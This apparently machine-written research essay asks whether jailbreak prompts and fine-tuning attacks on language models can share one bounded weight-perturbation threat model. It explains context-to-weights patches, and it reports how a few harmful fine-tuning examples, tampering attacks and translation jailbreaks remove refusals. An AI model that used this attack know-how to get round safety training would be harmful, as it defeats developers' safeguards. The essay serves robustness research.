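# Can prompt attacks on language models be treated as bounded changes to the weights?

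## Prompts, weights and what a bounded-perturbation threat model claims

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The prediction depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and on the context, all the text before the token the model is processing. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Attackers get around these refusals by writing prompts that make a model comply or by altering its weights.

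Security researchers usually begin with a threat model, which states what an attacker can do and what should stay true regardless. They have mostly used separate threat models for prompt attacks and weight attacks, but a theorem about transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, has raised the possibility of merging the two. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer that has read a prompt gives the same output as one that hasn't read it but whose weights have been suitably changed. If a prompt amounts to a change in the weights, a developer could perhaps cover both kinds of attack with a single safety property, that the model stays safe under every weight change up to a certain size.

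### What a transformer block does

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically thousands long, and a stack of blocks then revises the vector step by step. Each block starts with attention, which computes a mixture of information from the earlier tokens and adds it to the vector of the current one. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, write the sum as

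v_C = x + Attn(C, x)

where x is the token's vector and C is the context. A feed-forward network, also known as a multilayer perceptron or MLP, then acts on v_C. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights W, applies a simple nonlinear function to the result and multiplies by a further matrix. The block adds the outcome to v_C and passes the total to the next block. (Modern designs also rescale the vector along the way, a step known as normalization, and many have two matrices side by side where the older design has one W.) After the last block the model converts the vector into a score for each possible next token.

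The context reaches the current token only through attention, because the feed-forward network processes one token's vector at a time. Removing the context therefore affects the feed-forward network only by changing its input vector. The theorem gives a change to W that compensates for this difference.

Dherin and colleagues set out to explain in-context learning rather than to study security. A model given a few worked examples in its prompt will often handle a new case correctly without any change to its weights, even if the pattern never occurred in its training data. Some attacks exploit this ability by filling the prompt with examples of a model complying.

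### Refusal, and two ways around it

A model trained only on raw text will continue a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore add safety training, usually based on human preferences between pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a separate reward model to score responses as people would, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization does not use a separate reward model. Its loss falls as the preferred response gains probability over the rejected one, relative to a reference copy of the model. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method, among others.

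In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong (2026) tried to locate refusal by transplanting weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. Across two pairs of models, transplanting the feed-forward weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as transplanting the attention weights. The feed-forward network is also the part modified in the context-to-weights theorem. This overlap is suggestive, but it does not show that prompts and fine-tuning make the same changes there.

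A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Defenses have improved, but the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers still succeeded around half the time when given 10 attempts.

A fine-tuning attack instead continues the training, often on very little data, until the safety behavior is gone. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) used just 10 harmful examples to raise GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%, according to figures quoted in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusals, though less.

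Fine-tuning is one kind of tampering attack, meaning an attack that alters a model's weights or internal activations. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They counted an attack as successful only if the model complied more while keeping most of its general ability, which they defined as a relative drop of at most 10% on a test of knowledge and reasoning. For every model, including five variants that researchers had hardened with published defenses, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

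### How attack success is counted

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it works. Somebody or something has to decide whether it worked, and this judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common version. With n requests and up to K attempts at each,

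attack success rate = (requests on which the judge accepts at least one response) / n.

The chance that an attack succeeds depends heavily on K, the number of attempts. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 1% chance of succeeding on a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, the same attack has a chance of 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%, of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

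The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three open-weight models, with 50 requests each. Attacks that translate the request into a less widely spoken language scored 96.0% when the judge only checked that refusal phrases were absent, but 2.7% when the judge was a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

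Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and the judge measures those quantities validly. Their analysis covers only prompts, and they note that attacks through the weights need a different setup. So a higher figure for a fine-tuning attack than for a jailbreak does not by itself establish which does more damage. The TamperBench figure of 0.74 is a score for how compliant, specific and convincing the responses are, not a share of requests.

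### The bounded threat model for images

In image classification the standard threat model is a distance. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it an influential formulation. An attacker takes an image x and adds a perturbation δ from an allowed set, for instance all perturbations that move no pixel by more than r. The defender wants

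label(x + δ) = label(x) for every δ of size at most r.

Training toward this goal involves two nested optimizations. The inner one looks for the allowed δ that raises the model's loss most, and the outer one adjusts the weights to reduce that worst loss. The goal is appealing because a model that meets it withstands every attack inside the bound, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But it is hard to meet. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under their strongest attacks, but only 46% on small color photographs. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, still describe even this "toy" problem as largely unsolved.

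The bound makes sense for images because a small enough change leaves the picture looking the same to a person, so the right label cannot have changed. Rando and colleagues remark that replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. Text offers no similar reason for a bound. Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that people do not check the inputs to language models, so attackers gain little by making an attack invisible. A dangerous answer is also unacceptable whatever prompt produced it, so there is no natural value for r. Moving the problem into the weights is attractive partly because distances between weights can at least be measured.

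### How large is a change to a matrix?

The distance between two matrices can be measured in several ways, and the choice matters. An example is the pair A, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), and B, with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4).

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is √(9 + 16) = 5 for both matrices. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. A turns (1, 0) into (3, 4), which has length 5, and stretches no vector by a larger factor, so its spectral norm is 5. B's largest stretch is of (0, 1), to length 4, so its spectral norm is 4. Rank is the number of independent directions in which a matrix's outputs can point. Every output of A is a multiple of (3, 4), so A has rank 1, while B has rank 2. A also sends (0, 1) to zero, and a rank-1 change to a weight matrix likewise leaves that matrix's output unchanged for many inputs.

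The two norms are equal for a rank-1 matrix but can differ widely for other matrices, and the gap grows with dimension. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of independent random entries with standard deviation 0.01 has a Frobenius norm of about 10 and a spectral norm of about 0.63. A rank-1 matrix with the same Frobenius norm has a spectral norm of 10, so it can stretch some vector about sixteen times as much. This matters because the weight change that matches a context in the basic version of the theorem has rank 1, while many robustness tests add random noise.

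The Frobenius norm is still the natural default. Evans and Tanner (2026) note in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* that if a change affects only one matrix, its Frobenius norm equals the Euclidean length of the change to the full list of weights. If it affects several matrices, the squared length of the full change is the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of the changes to each matrix.

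### The same statement for weights

Write θ for all the weights of the deployed model and Δ for a change to them. The weight version of the threat model then reads

safe(θ + Δ) for every Δ of size at most r.

The set of all such θ + Δ is a weight neighborhood of radius r, and a proof that the statement holds for a given model is a certificate.

This form of claim predates its use on language models. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai and colleagues, 2021) bounded how far a weight change of limited norm could shrink a classifier's margin, the gap between two labels' scores. Evans and Tanner instead derived the smallest change to one layer that produces a chosen change in the output. They found that the smallest change that alters the outputs on k inputs and preserves the rest has rank at most k.

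Yang and colleagues wrote the condition for safety training. They minimize the alignment loss L at its worst point within a radius ρ, that is, the maximum of L(θ + ε) over all ε of size at most ρ, with ε confined to a small set of weights that they identify as critical to safety. They also define a "bypass boundary", the radius within which weight changes do not lead to unsafe behavior. Near a point where the loss is flat to first order, moving a distance d in the steepest direction raises it by about λd²/2, where λ is the largest curvature. If behavior counts as unsafe once the loss passes a threshold τ, the boundary lies at roughly

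d = √(2(τ − L(θ)) / λ).

For example, if the loss is 0.5 below the threshold and the curvature is 100, the radius is 0.1. Halving the loss margin or doubling the curvature divides the radius by √2. This estimate uses the curvature at a single point, so it can be wrong farther from that point.

"Safe" also needs a definition, and it can't be that the model never complies. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 plain requests with no jailbreak, 100 times each at a common default setting. For half of the requests, the stricter judge counted at least one response as complying. Every neighborhood of the weights includes the unchanged weights, so this model would fail such a definition before anybody attacked it. In practice, the definition has to specify a set of requests, a judge and a tolerated failure rate.

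### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The step from the theorem to a single threat model runs through three separate claims:

- Existence: for every prompt, some weight change gives the same output without the prompt.
- Smallness: that weight change is always small.
- Transfer: a model that is safe under all small weight changes is safe under all prompts.

The existence claim has been proved under stated conditions, chiefly that certain internal quantities are not zero. Goldwaser and colleagues extended the result to current designs such as Gemma and Llama. Innocenti and Achour (2025) independently extended it to later blocks and other token positions in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*. The dispute is about whether the weight changes are small and about transfer.

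A weight change that matches a prompt's effect is not necessarily small. Dherin and colleagues show that their weight change is the smallest that matches the context at the entrance to the feed-forward network, but even that change may be large. Wherever the theorem applies, the changes are bounded in a trivial sense. A finite vocabulary and context window allow only finitely many prompts, so one of the matching changes must be the largest. This bound is useful only if the model can stay safe under every weight change within it, which the theorem does not guarantee.

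If each prompt matched a single weight change within r, a model that is safe under every change within r would be safe against every prompt. But the matching change differs from token to token. A 200-token answer to a jailbreak corresponds to up to 200 altered models that contribute one token each, whereas a fine-tuned model is one altered model that writes the whole answer. A safety test on whole answers from single altered models therefore does not obviously cover answers whose tokens come from different altered models. Resistance to prompts also does not guarantee resistance to small weight changes. A model could withstand every prompt and still lose its refusals to a tiny fine-tuning step, if no prompt produces a weight change in the harmful direction.

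Researchers have taken three positions on the disputed claims. Chen and colleagues hold that jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks exploit the same fragility in the weights, and that enlarging the region of weights in which a model keeps its behavior would protect against both. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, use weight attacks as a stress test for prompts that nobody has thought of yet, which doesn't require the two kinds of attack to be equivalent. Critics can draw on Rando and colleagues, and on Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, to argue that a distance bound is a poor description of what attackers of language models do, and that a guarantee within that bound can create false confidence.

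## How a prompt can be rewritten as a change to the weights

Supporters of all three positions accept the theorem about prompts and weights but disagree about how much follows from it. That depends on which matrix changes in the proof, for which token and under what conditions.

### The rank-one formula

Dherin and colleagues start with a simplified transformer block in which attention passes its output straight to the feed-forward network, without adding the token's own vector x. Let a be the attention output for the current token when the model reads it without the context, and a_C the output when the context is there. The context reaches the network only through this vector, so a change ΔW to the network's first matrix W gives the same output without the context if

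(W + ΔW) a = W a_C.

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves ΔW a = b, where b = W(a_C − a) is the correction that the context makes for this token. Infinitely many matrices satisfy this equation, because it fixes what ΔW does to one vector and leaves the rest open. The one with the smallest Frobenius norm is

ΔW = W(a_C − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and b aᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is b_i times a_j. Since aᵀa equals ‖a‖², multiplying ΔW by a gives b, as required. Every output of ΔW is a multiple of b, so ΔW has rank one.

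No other solution is as small. Any other solution has the form ΔW + N, where N sends a to zero. Each row of N is then perpendicular to a, while each row of ΔW is a multiple of a, so the squared norms add:

‖ΔW + N‖² = ‖ΔW‖² + ‖N‖².

The total is smallest when N is zero. The only condition is that a is not zero. The smallest solution has norm ‖W(a_C − a)‖ / ‖a‖, which is also its spectral norm because the matrix has rank one. The length of the context affects this norm only through a_C.

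This kind of change is an implicit weight patch. It is implicit because the hardware never computes it. The patch describes a different computation that would have given the same result.

The theorem also allows for removing only part of the context. If a prompt consists of a developer's instructions, a long block of examples and a question, one can turn just the examples into a patch and compute *a* with the instructions and question still in place. For a jailbreak, the harmful request can stay in the prompt while the patch replaces the text around it.

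A change smaller than ΔW might still give the same output, because the rest of the network may produce that output for several different values of W a_C. For example, ReLU, a common nonlinear function, replaces every negative number with zero, so −1 and −5 have the same effect after it. The norm of the patch is therefore an upper bound on the distance to a model that behaves the same way on this token. This helps the bounded threat model, since a weight neighborhood might cover a prompt even if the patch from the formula lies outside it.

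### A two-by-two example

Let W be the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), which doubles the first coordinate of a vector and keeps the second. Suppose that for some token a = (1, 0), and that the context moves this to a_C = (0.8, 0.6). Then a_C − a = (−0.2, 0.6), and multiplying by W gives b = (−0.4, 0.6). Since a has length 1, the patch is

ΔW = b aᵀ, with rows (−0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0).

Its norm is √(0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.72, roughly a third of the norm of W. The patched matrix sends (1, 0) to (1.6, 0.6), the same vector that W produces from a_C.

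A second token has a = (0, 1), which the same context changes to a_C = (0.6, 0.8), so the correct result is W a_C = (1.2, 0.8). But the second column of the patch is zero, so the patched matrix maps (0, 1) to (0, 1), as it would without the context. This token needs its own patch, with a first column of zeros and a second column of (1.2, −0.2). The norm of that patch is about 1.22.

More generally, the first patch adds b(a·u)/‖a‖² to the result for any other vector u, where a·u is the dot product. This is the first token's correction, scaled by how much u overlaps with a. A token whose vector is perpendicular to a gets no correction, while a token with a similar vector gets nearly all of it, whether or not the context would have moved that token the same way. Dherin and colleagues call the patch "conservative" because it leaves W unchanged in every direction perpendicular to a. For the same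 reason, the patch poorly predicts what the context does to the next token.

The patch is therefore token-dependent: each new token in an answer needs its own.

The usual way to compare the patches for different tokens is to treat each matrix as a long list of numbers and compute the cosine between them. The cosine is 1 for patches that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For two rank-one patches, it is the product of two ordinary cosines, one between the b vectors and one between the a vectors. In the example above it is zero, because the two a vectors are perpendicular.

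*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, by Innocenti and Achour, measured such cosines in a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The pattern of alignment among tokens looked similar from block to block, but the last token's patches in different blocks had no clear relation. In the paper's version of the formula, all patches within a block share the same a, so the comparison among tokens reflects only the b vectors. That comparison doesn't show whether one token's patch would work for another.

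### From one block to a whole model

In a real block, a patch to W corrects only what passes through the feed-forward network. The block also has a residual connection, which adds v_C directly to the network's output. Without the context, this connection adds v instead, so the block's output is off by v_C − v.

In older transformers, the feed-forward network ends by adding a fixed vector called a bias. Dherin and colleagues add v_C − v to this bias. Their correction resembles a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behavior.

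Gemma and Llama have no such bias, and Goldwaser and colleagues had to find somewhere else to put the difference. In Llama and Falcon the network ends with another matrix, which acts on some vector y. A second rank-one patch, (v_C − v)yᵀ/‖y‖², adds exactly the missing amount. Gemma is more awkward. Its network ends with a normalization step that rescales the result and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. The patch changes these numbers, adding to the i-th one

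(v_C − v)_i / h_i,

where h is the vector just before the multiplication. This fails if any coordinate of h is zero, and gives huge values if one is close to zero.

Goldwaser and colleagues then state the general requirements for a block. They split the feed-forward part into an inner function f and an outer function g, so that the block outputs v + g(f(v)).

- f is input-controllable if, for any change from one nonzero input to another, some change to f's weights has the same effect on its output.
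- g is output-controllable if, for any fixed nonzero input and any chosen vector, some change to g's weights adds exactly that vector to its output.

If both hold, an exact patch exists whenever the vectors involved are nonzero. The patch changes f so that it acts as if it had received v_C, and changes g so that it adds the missing v_C − v. The argument covers most current designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, the active networks share the correction. In GPT-J, attention and the feed-forward network run in parallel, so the context never enters the feed-forward network and only g has to change.

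Output controllability can fail if a block ends with a normalization step whose multipliers are fixed at one. In four dimensions, this step always produces a vector of length 2, so changing the earlier weights can move the result by at most 4, the distance between opposite points on a sphere of radius 2. If the context shifts the residual route by 5, no patch to those weights can match that shift. Goldwaser and colleagues prove the general result and add that no real architecture is built this way.

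The method extends to a full model one block at a time. The first block receives the token's starting vector, which is the same with or without the context, so a patch can make the block's output match what it would be with the context. The second block then receives the same input as it would with the context, so it can be patched in the same way, and so on to the last block. To compute the patches, one runs the model once with the context and records each block's output, then patches a copy that runs without the context, from the first block to the last. Each block in the copy receives the actual output of the patched block below it, so later patches correct earlier rounding errors.

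The proof allows many choices of where to make the changes. In theory, changing only the last few blocks, or even just the last one, could reproduce the effect of the whole context. When Goldwaser and colleagues tried this on Gemma, patching only the last block caused numerical problems. Patching fewer blocks reduced the changes to the matrices but increased the changes to the normalization multipliers, which were orders of magnitude larger. A prompt therefore doesn't correspond to a single weight change, and any claim about the size of the change must specify which weights may change.

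### Tests on working models

Dherin and colleagues checked their equations on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression. Across 100 test tasks, the outputs of its blocks with the context differed from those with the patches by about 10⁻⁶.

Goldwaser and colleagues used Gemma 3, with prompts such as a request for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. For each new token, they recomputed the patches to absorb the prompt and all the text generated so far, then ran the patched model with no context. If the patched model picked a different token from the original model, they recorded a mismatch and continued with the original model's token.

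Every token matched with 32-bit numbers (float32), but only 87.5% matched with bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, mainly because of the division by h. A more stable version of the update restored 100% agreement by putting most of the correction into the network's last matrix and leaving only a small remainder for the multipliers. Falcon-7B, which has no normalization at the end of the block, matched completely in both formats without the stable version. The method also worked on a larger Gemma model with an image in the context.

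The patches come from activations recorded while the model runs with the context, so the algebra already guarantees a match in exact arithmetic. The tests show that rounding errors in a deep network don't ruin that match. They are not evidence that the model works by patching itself, and Goldwaser and colleagues say so explicitly. They also don't provide a way to find a prompt's patches without first running the prompt.

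### Fitting one patch to many tokens

The closest counterpart to fine-tuning is a static patch, a single weight change that approximates the context's effect on all later tokens.

Fitting one is a least-squares problem. For a sample of tokens, collect the vectors a_1, …, a_n and the corrections b_1, …, b_n that each of them needs, then choose the matrix M that minimizes the sum of ‖M a_i − b_i‖². Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, derive the solution

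M = (Σ b_i a_iᵀ)(Σ a_i a_iᵀ)⁻¹,

which is unique if the a vectors span the whole space.

In the two-by-two example the second factor is the identity matrix, so M is the sum of the two patches, with rows (−0.4, 1.2) and (0.6, −0.2). It has rank two and norm 1.41, larger than either patch alone, and it gives both tokens exactly the right correction. But a third token with a = (0.6, 0.8) would get the correction (0.72, 0.20) regardless of how the context would have changed it. In d dimensions a static patch can fit d tokens exactly if their vectors are linearly independent. For any further tokens, it is accurate only to the extent that the correction is a linear function of a, and there is no reason to expect that with ordinary attention.

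Dherin and colleagues tried this on a one-layer transformer that does linear regression. They fitted the patch on between 1 and 100 queries and tested it on 100 others. When they used few queries to fit the patch, it did well on those queries but badly on the test queries. This gap closed as they used more queries to fit it.

Mazzawi and colleagues moved to a language model, Gemma 3 1B. They fitted a matrix patch for each layer, together with an average shift to stand in for the residual correction. For adding or multiplying three single-digit numbers, 10 examples were enough for the patched model to reach 100% accuracy without the instruction. The figure is the best score over ten rounds of fitting, on 20 test problems. Other tasks were harder:

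- For an instruction to rewrite toxic sentences politely, the patch cut measured toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, against 6.7% with the real instruction. The rewrites were less faithful to the reference versions (62.2 against 68.1 on a similarity score).
- For translating single French words into English, the patched model scored 92.7% and the prompted model 97.4%, again by a measure of similarity in meaning.
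- For naming the capital of a country, or the country of a capital, accuracy was 47.6% with the patch and 79.0% with the instruction.

The most informative experiment used made-up dictionaries, which the model could not have learned in training. With the dictionary in its context, the original model answered every question correctly. The patched model had to answer without the dictionary, first on the question wordings used to fit the patch and then on new ones.

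| Dictionary entries | Accuracy, same wordings | Accuracy, new wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

With 32 entries, rewording the question cut accuracy by more than half. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and suggest that better regularization (a penalty on large patches) might help. The drop may therefore be due more to the current fitting method than to static patches in general.

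The toxicity result is the most encouraging for the single threat model, because 10 examples and a single round of fitting were enough to broadly change how the model writes. A jailbreak might compress equally well if it works by making the model more willing to comply in general. If it depends on many details of a long prompt, the dictionary results are probably the better guide. This is a guess, because none of these experiments used a jailbreak. A static patch is also an approximation, so a safety guarantee that relies on one would have to account for its errors.

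### When attention is linear

In one kind of attention, a fixed matrix captures the context exactly. In any attention layer, each context token i supplies two vectors, a key k_i and a value v_i, and the current token supplies a query q. The layer compares the query with each key and uses the results to mix the values. Standard attention passes these comparisons through softmax, which turns them into positive attention weights that sum to one. Each attention weight therefore depends nonlinearly on the query.

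Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the dot product of query and key as the weight. The context's contribution becomes

Σ (k_i·q) v_i = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q = S q.

The matrix S contains everything the layer retains from the context, and it is the same for every query. Suppose two context tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values (3, 1) and (0, 2). Then S has rows (3, 0) and (1, 2). For the query (1, 1), S q = (3, 3), which is the sum of the two values.

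The token-dependence only partly disappears in such models. Dherin and colleagues show that the patch to W in this case is W S q aᵀ/‖a‖², which still contains the current token's q and a. S is fixed, but it belongs to the attention layer rather than the feed-forward weights.

S can't simply be merged into the existing attention weights either. Adding it to the matrix that produces the values would give the right output for the next token, but it would also change the values that this token passes on to later ones, so the layer has to store S separately. This fits with a 2024 result by Brian Chen, Tianyang Hu and colleagues, discussed by Dherin and colleagues, that a context can't be converted exactly into attention weights in standard architectures but can be in linear-attention models with extra bias terms.

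A model with only such layers would come close to meeting the requirements of the single threat model. A prompt would amount to one set of matrices, the same for every token of the answer, so a bound on their size would apply to the whole answer. In a model that mixes linear and softmax layers, the matrices for the softmax layers would still differ from token to token.

### Is in-context learning gradient descent?

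Some researchers go much further than saying that a patch exists, and claim that a model reading examples in its prompt is in effect running gradient descent on its own weights. Gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all neural networks, measures how the loss changes with each weight and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. If this claim were true, a prompt full of harmful examples would be a fine-tuning attack by another route, and the case for a single threat model would be very strong.

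The best evidence for this comes from linear regression. *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023) credits von Oswald and colleagues with showing that one layer of linear attention can carry out one step of gradient descent. The idea is easiest to see with a single weight w, a prediction wx and the loss

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w x_i − y_i)².

Suppose the prompt contains two examples of the rule y = 2x, (1, 2) and (2, 4). At w = 0, the gradient is −(1·2 + 2·4)/2 = −5. One step of size 0.4 moves w to 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6. Linear attention computes the same answer directly. With the x_i as keys, the y_i as values and 3 as the query, it gives (3·1)·2 + (3·2)·4 = 30, and multiplying by 0.4/2 gives 6.

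*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a model with one layer of linear self-attention can do no better in context than one step of gradient descent. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) uses kernel gradient descent to propose a related account of how transformers might learn to classify in context.

Dherin and colleagues connect their patches to this work by showing that each new prompt token's change to the patched weights has the form of a gradient step on some loss. With linear attention and suitably chosen weights, these changes add up to exactly one step of gradient descent on the regression loss.

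They also note that the general gradient form follows algebraically from how the updates add up. For any sequence W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i, even one made of random matrices, one can define a loss whose gradient is −G_i divided by the step size, so that gradient descent on that loss produces the sequence. The informative part is the content of each step, which is the extra effect of one more token on the attention output. The formula also holds for untrained models, which have not learned any task.

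In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the bolder claim that in-context learning in realistic language models is a kind of implicit fine-tuning. Two later papers dispute this.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that some transformer weights exist for which in-context learning is gradient descent on a given task. The second is that this is true of any model pretrained on text in the ordinary way. The regression constructions support only the first, and the weights they require are very unlike those of real models. For a model with LLaMA-7B's dimensions, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero.

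They also use a stricter definition of equivalence than the patch theorem. An algorithm counts as equivalent to in-context learning only if it turns the examples into one set of weights that gives the right output for every query. A token-dependent patch does not meet this definition, while an exact static patch would.

Shen and colleagues mainly argue that language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt, whereas ordinary gradient descent is not, because it averages over all the examples. This rules out full-batch gradient descent as an explanation of how models learn from a prompt, but not versions that process examples one at a time, so the researchers tested those too. With eight examples in 10 different orders, LLaMA-7B's predictions varied considerably more when the examples were in the prompt than when the model was trained on them.

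They also compared the predictions directly on four classification datasets. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one than between two prompted models with the examples in different orders. I put less weight on this result because they fine-tuned for 200 passes over at most eight examples, while the theory is about one or a few small training steps. They note that training that long on so little data tends to cause overfitting.

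Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, re-examined the evidence of Dai and colleagues, who had used cosine similarity to compare how a model's attention outputs change when examples are in the prompt and when the model is trained on them. Deutch and colleagues found that the original measure normalized the vectors before subtracting them, so two unrelated random changes could score 0.25. Without the normalization, the average similarity over six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

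The other problem was the lack of a suitable baseline. Deutch and colleagues ran the same comparison on a model with random weights, which can't learn from examples in its prompt. On four of five datasets, the random model scored at least as high as the trained one. On a second measure, which compares changes in where the model attends, the trained model scored higher on three of the five.

They also point to a structural difference. When a model reads a prompt, each layer's computation depends only on the layers below it. In fine-tuning, a layer's update also depends on the layers above it, because the gradient travels backward from the output. A variant of gradient descent without this dependence raised the average cosine similarity from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low.

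Both papers undermine the inference that because a prompt acts like some change to the weights, it acts like the change that training on it would produce. Neither casts doubt on the patch theorem, which holds whether or not the patch improves anything.

### How closely do patches match fine-tuning steps?

Dherin and colleagues compared implicit patches with fine-tuning in a transformer trained on linear regression. They gave the model a growing number of examples in its context and computed the implicit patch for a test query. They also fine-tuned the feed-forward weights on the same examples. The patches and the fine-tuning reduced the error on the query in similar ways. Dherin and colleagues describe the patches and the fine-tuning gradients as "highly aligned" by cosine similarity, and plot the values without giving a summary number.

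Some of this alignment may come from the structure of the network. When a model trains on a single token, the gradient for W is also a rank-one matrix, g aᵀ, where a is the input to W and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to W's output. A fine-tuning step and a patch therefore have the same form. The patch's column vector is W(a_C − a), which reflects what attention brought in from the context, while the fine-tuning step's is −g, the direction that lowers the loss. The two column vectors align only if the context happens to shift W's output in the same direction as fine-tuning would.

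In the two-by-two example, the first token's patch has the column (−0.4, 0.6). Its cosine with the change from training on the same token depends heavily on the direction of training. The cosine would be 0.83 if training pushed the output toward (0, 1) and −0.55 if it pushed the output toward (1, 0).

A high cosine is expected on linear regression, because the model was trained to use the examples in its context to reduce the same error that fine-tuning reduces. A language model's pretraining has no such narrow target. The results of Deutch and colleagues also suggest that such cosines can mislead without a comparison to an untrained network, although they measured attention outputs rather than patches. The regression result shows that prompts and fine-tuning can change the weights in similar directions, but it is weak evidence that a jailbreak and a fine-tuning attack on a language model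 do so.

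## The case for one threat model covering prompts and fine-tuning

Advocates of a single threat model think a developer can assess both prompts and fine-tuning by asking how far the weights can move from their deployed values before the model becomes unsafe.

### The argument in premises

The argument has four premises:

- For every prompt there are weight changes, one for each token of the answer, that produce the same answer without the prompt.
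- For any prompt that an attacker can realistically use, none of these changes is larger than some size r₁.
- A fine-tuning attack within the attacker's budget moves the weights by at most r₂.
- The model stays safe under every weight change of size up to r, where r is at least as large as r₁ and r₂.

If all four premises hold, neither attack works. For example, if r₁ = 3 and r₂ = 4, a model that is safe within a radius of 4 resists both. The context-to-weights theorem supplies the first premise. Safety throughout the neighborhood is a goal for the developer, not a claim about today's models, so the main factual question is how large the changes are. Advocates have some reason to expect small ones. Attention averages over the context instead of adding it up, so a longer prompt doesn't automatically push the output further. An attack that trains on ten examples for a few steps is also unlikely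 to move the weights far.

One gap in the argument is that each token needs its own patch. An advocate can close it by requiring safety at every step. The patch replaces the jailbreak text, so the model reads only the plain request and the answer so far. Suppose that, while the answer is still harmless, the next token makes it harmful with probability at most ε for every model in the neighborhood. An answer of T tokens then turns harmful with probability at most Tε, even if every token comes from a different model. With ε = 0.00001 and 200 tokens, that is 0.2%. The conclusion then follows, though this requirement is stricter than safety on whole answers from single models, and somebody has to define the point at which an answer turns harmful.

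### One cause and one remedy

Chen and colleagues give the fullest statement of this position. They ask why harmless fine-tuning sometimes erodes safety, why a few steps of malicious fine-tuning destroy it, and why attackers with access to the weights find jailbreaks so easily. They suggest that all three have the same cause, at least in part. A model's behavior survives random changes to its weights within a region they call a basin, but a few directions lead straight out of it. An attacker can look for those directions by training the model or by changing its input.

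They propose enlarging the basin, which they argue would help harmless fine-tuning preserve safety, weaken malicious fine-tuning and make jailbreaks harder. A theorem connects resistance to random changes with resistance to changes an attacker has chosen. It applies to a model that runs with random noise added to its weights, and it shows that the larger the basin, the more slowly the average safety score can fall as the weights move in any direction.

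The weakest part of Chen and colleagues' case is the step from weights to jailbreaks, which they call heuristic. It covers only the first layer, where swapping one token for another resembles a change to the weights, and it doesn't extend to attacks that greatly change the number of tokens. The context-to-weights theorem is a better foundation because it covers every layer and allows context of any length. The strongest version of the argument therefore combines the theorem with their diagnosis and remedy.

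They tested the remedy on a small scale by training a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch, adding random noise to the weights before computing each update. They then fine-tuned it on a set of ordinary instructions. The model lost less of its earlier ability than models trained with a standard optimizer or with two other methods meant to make models less sensitive to weight changes. It learned more slowly at first but later closed much of the gap. The results are encouraging evidence about forgetting but not about jailbreaks, since a model of this kind doesn't refuse requests in the first place.

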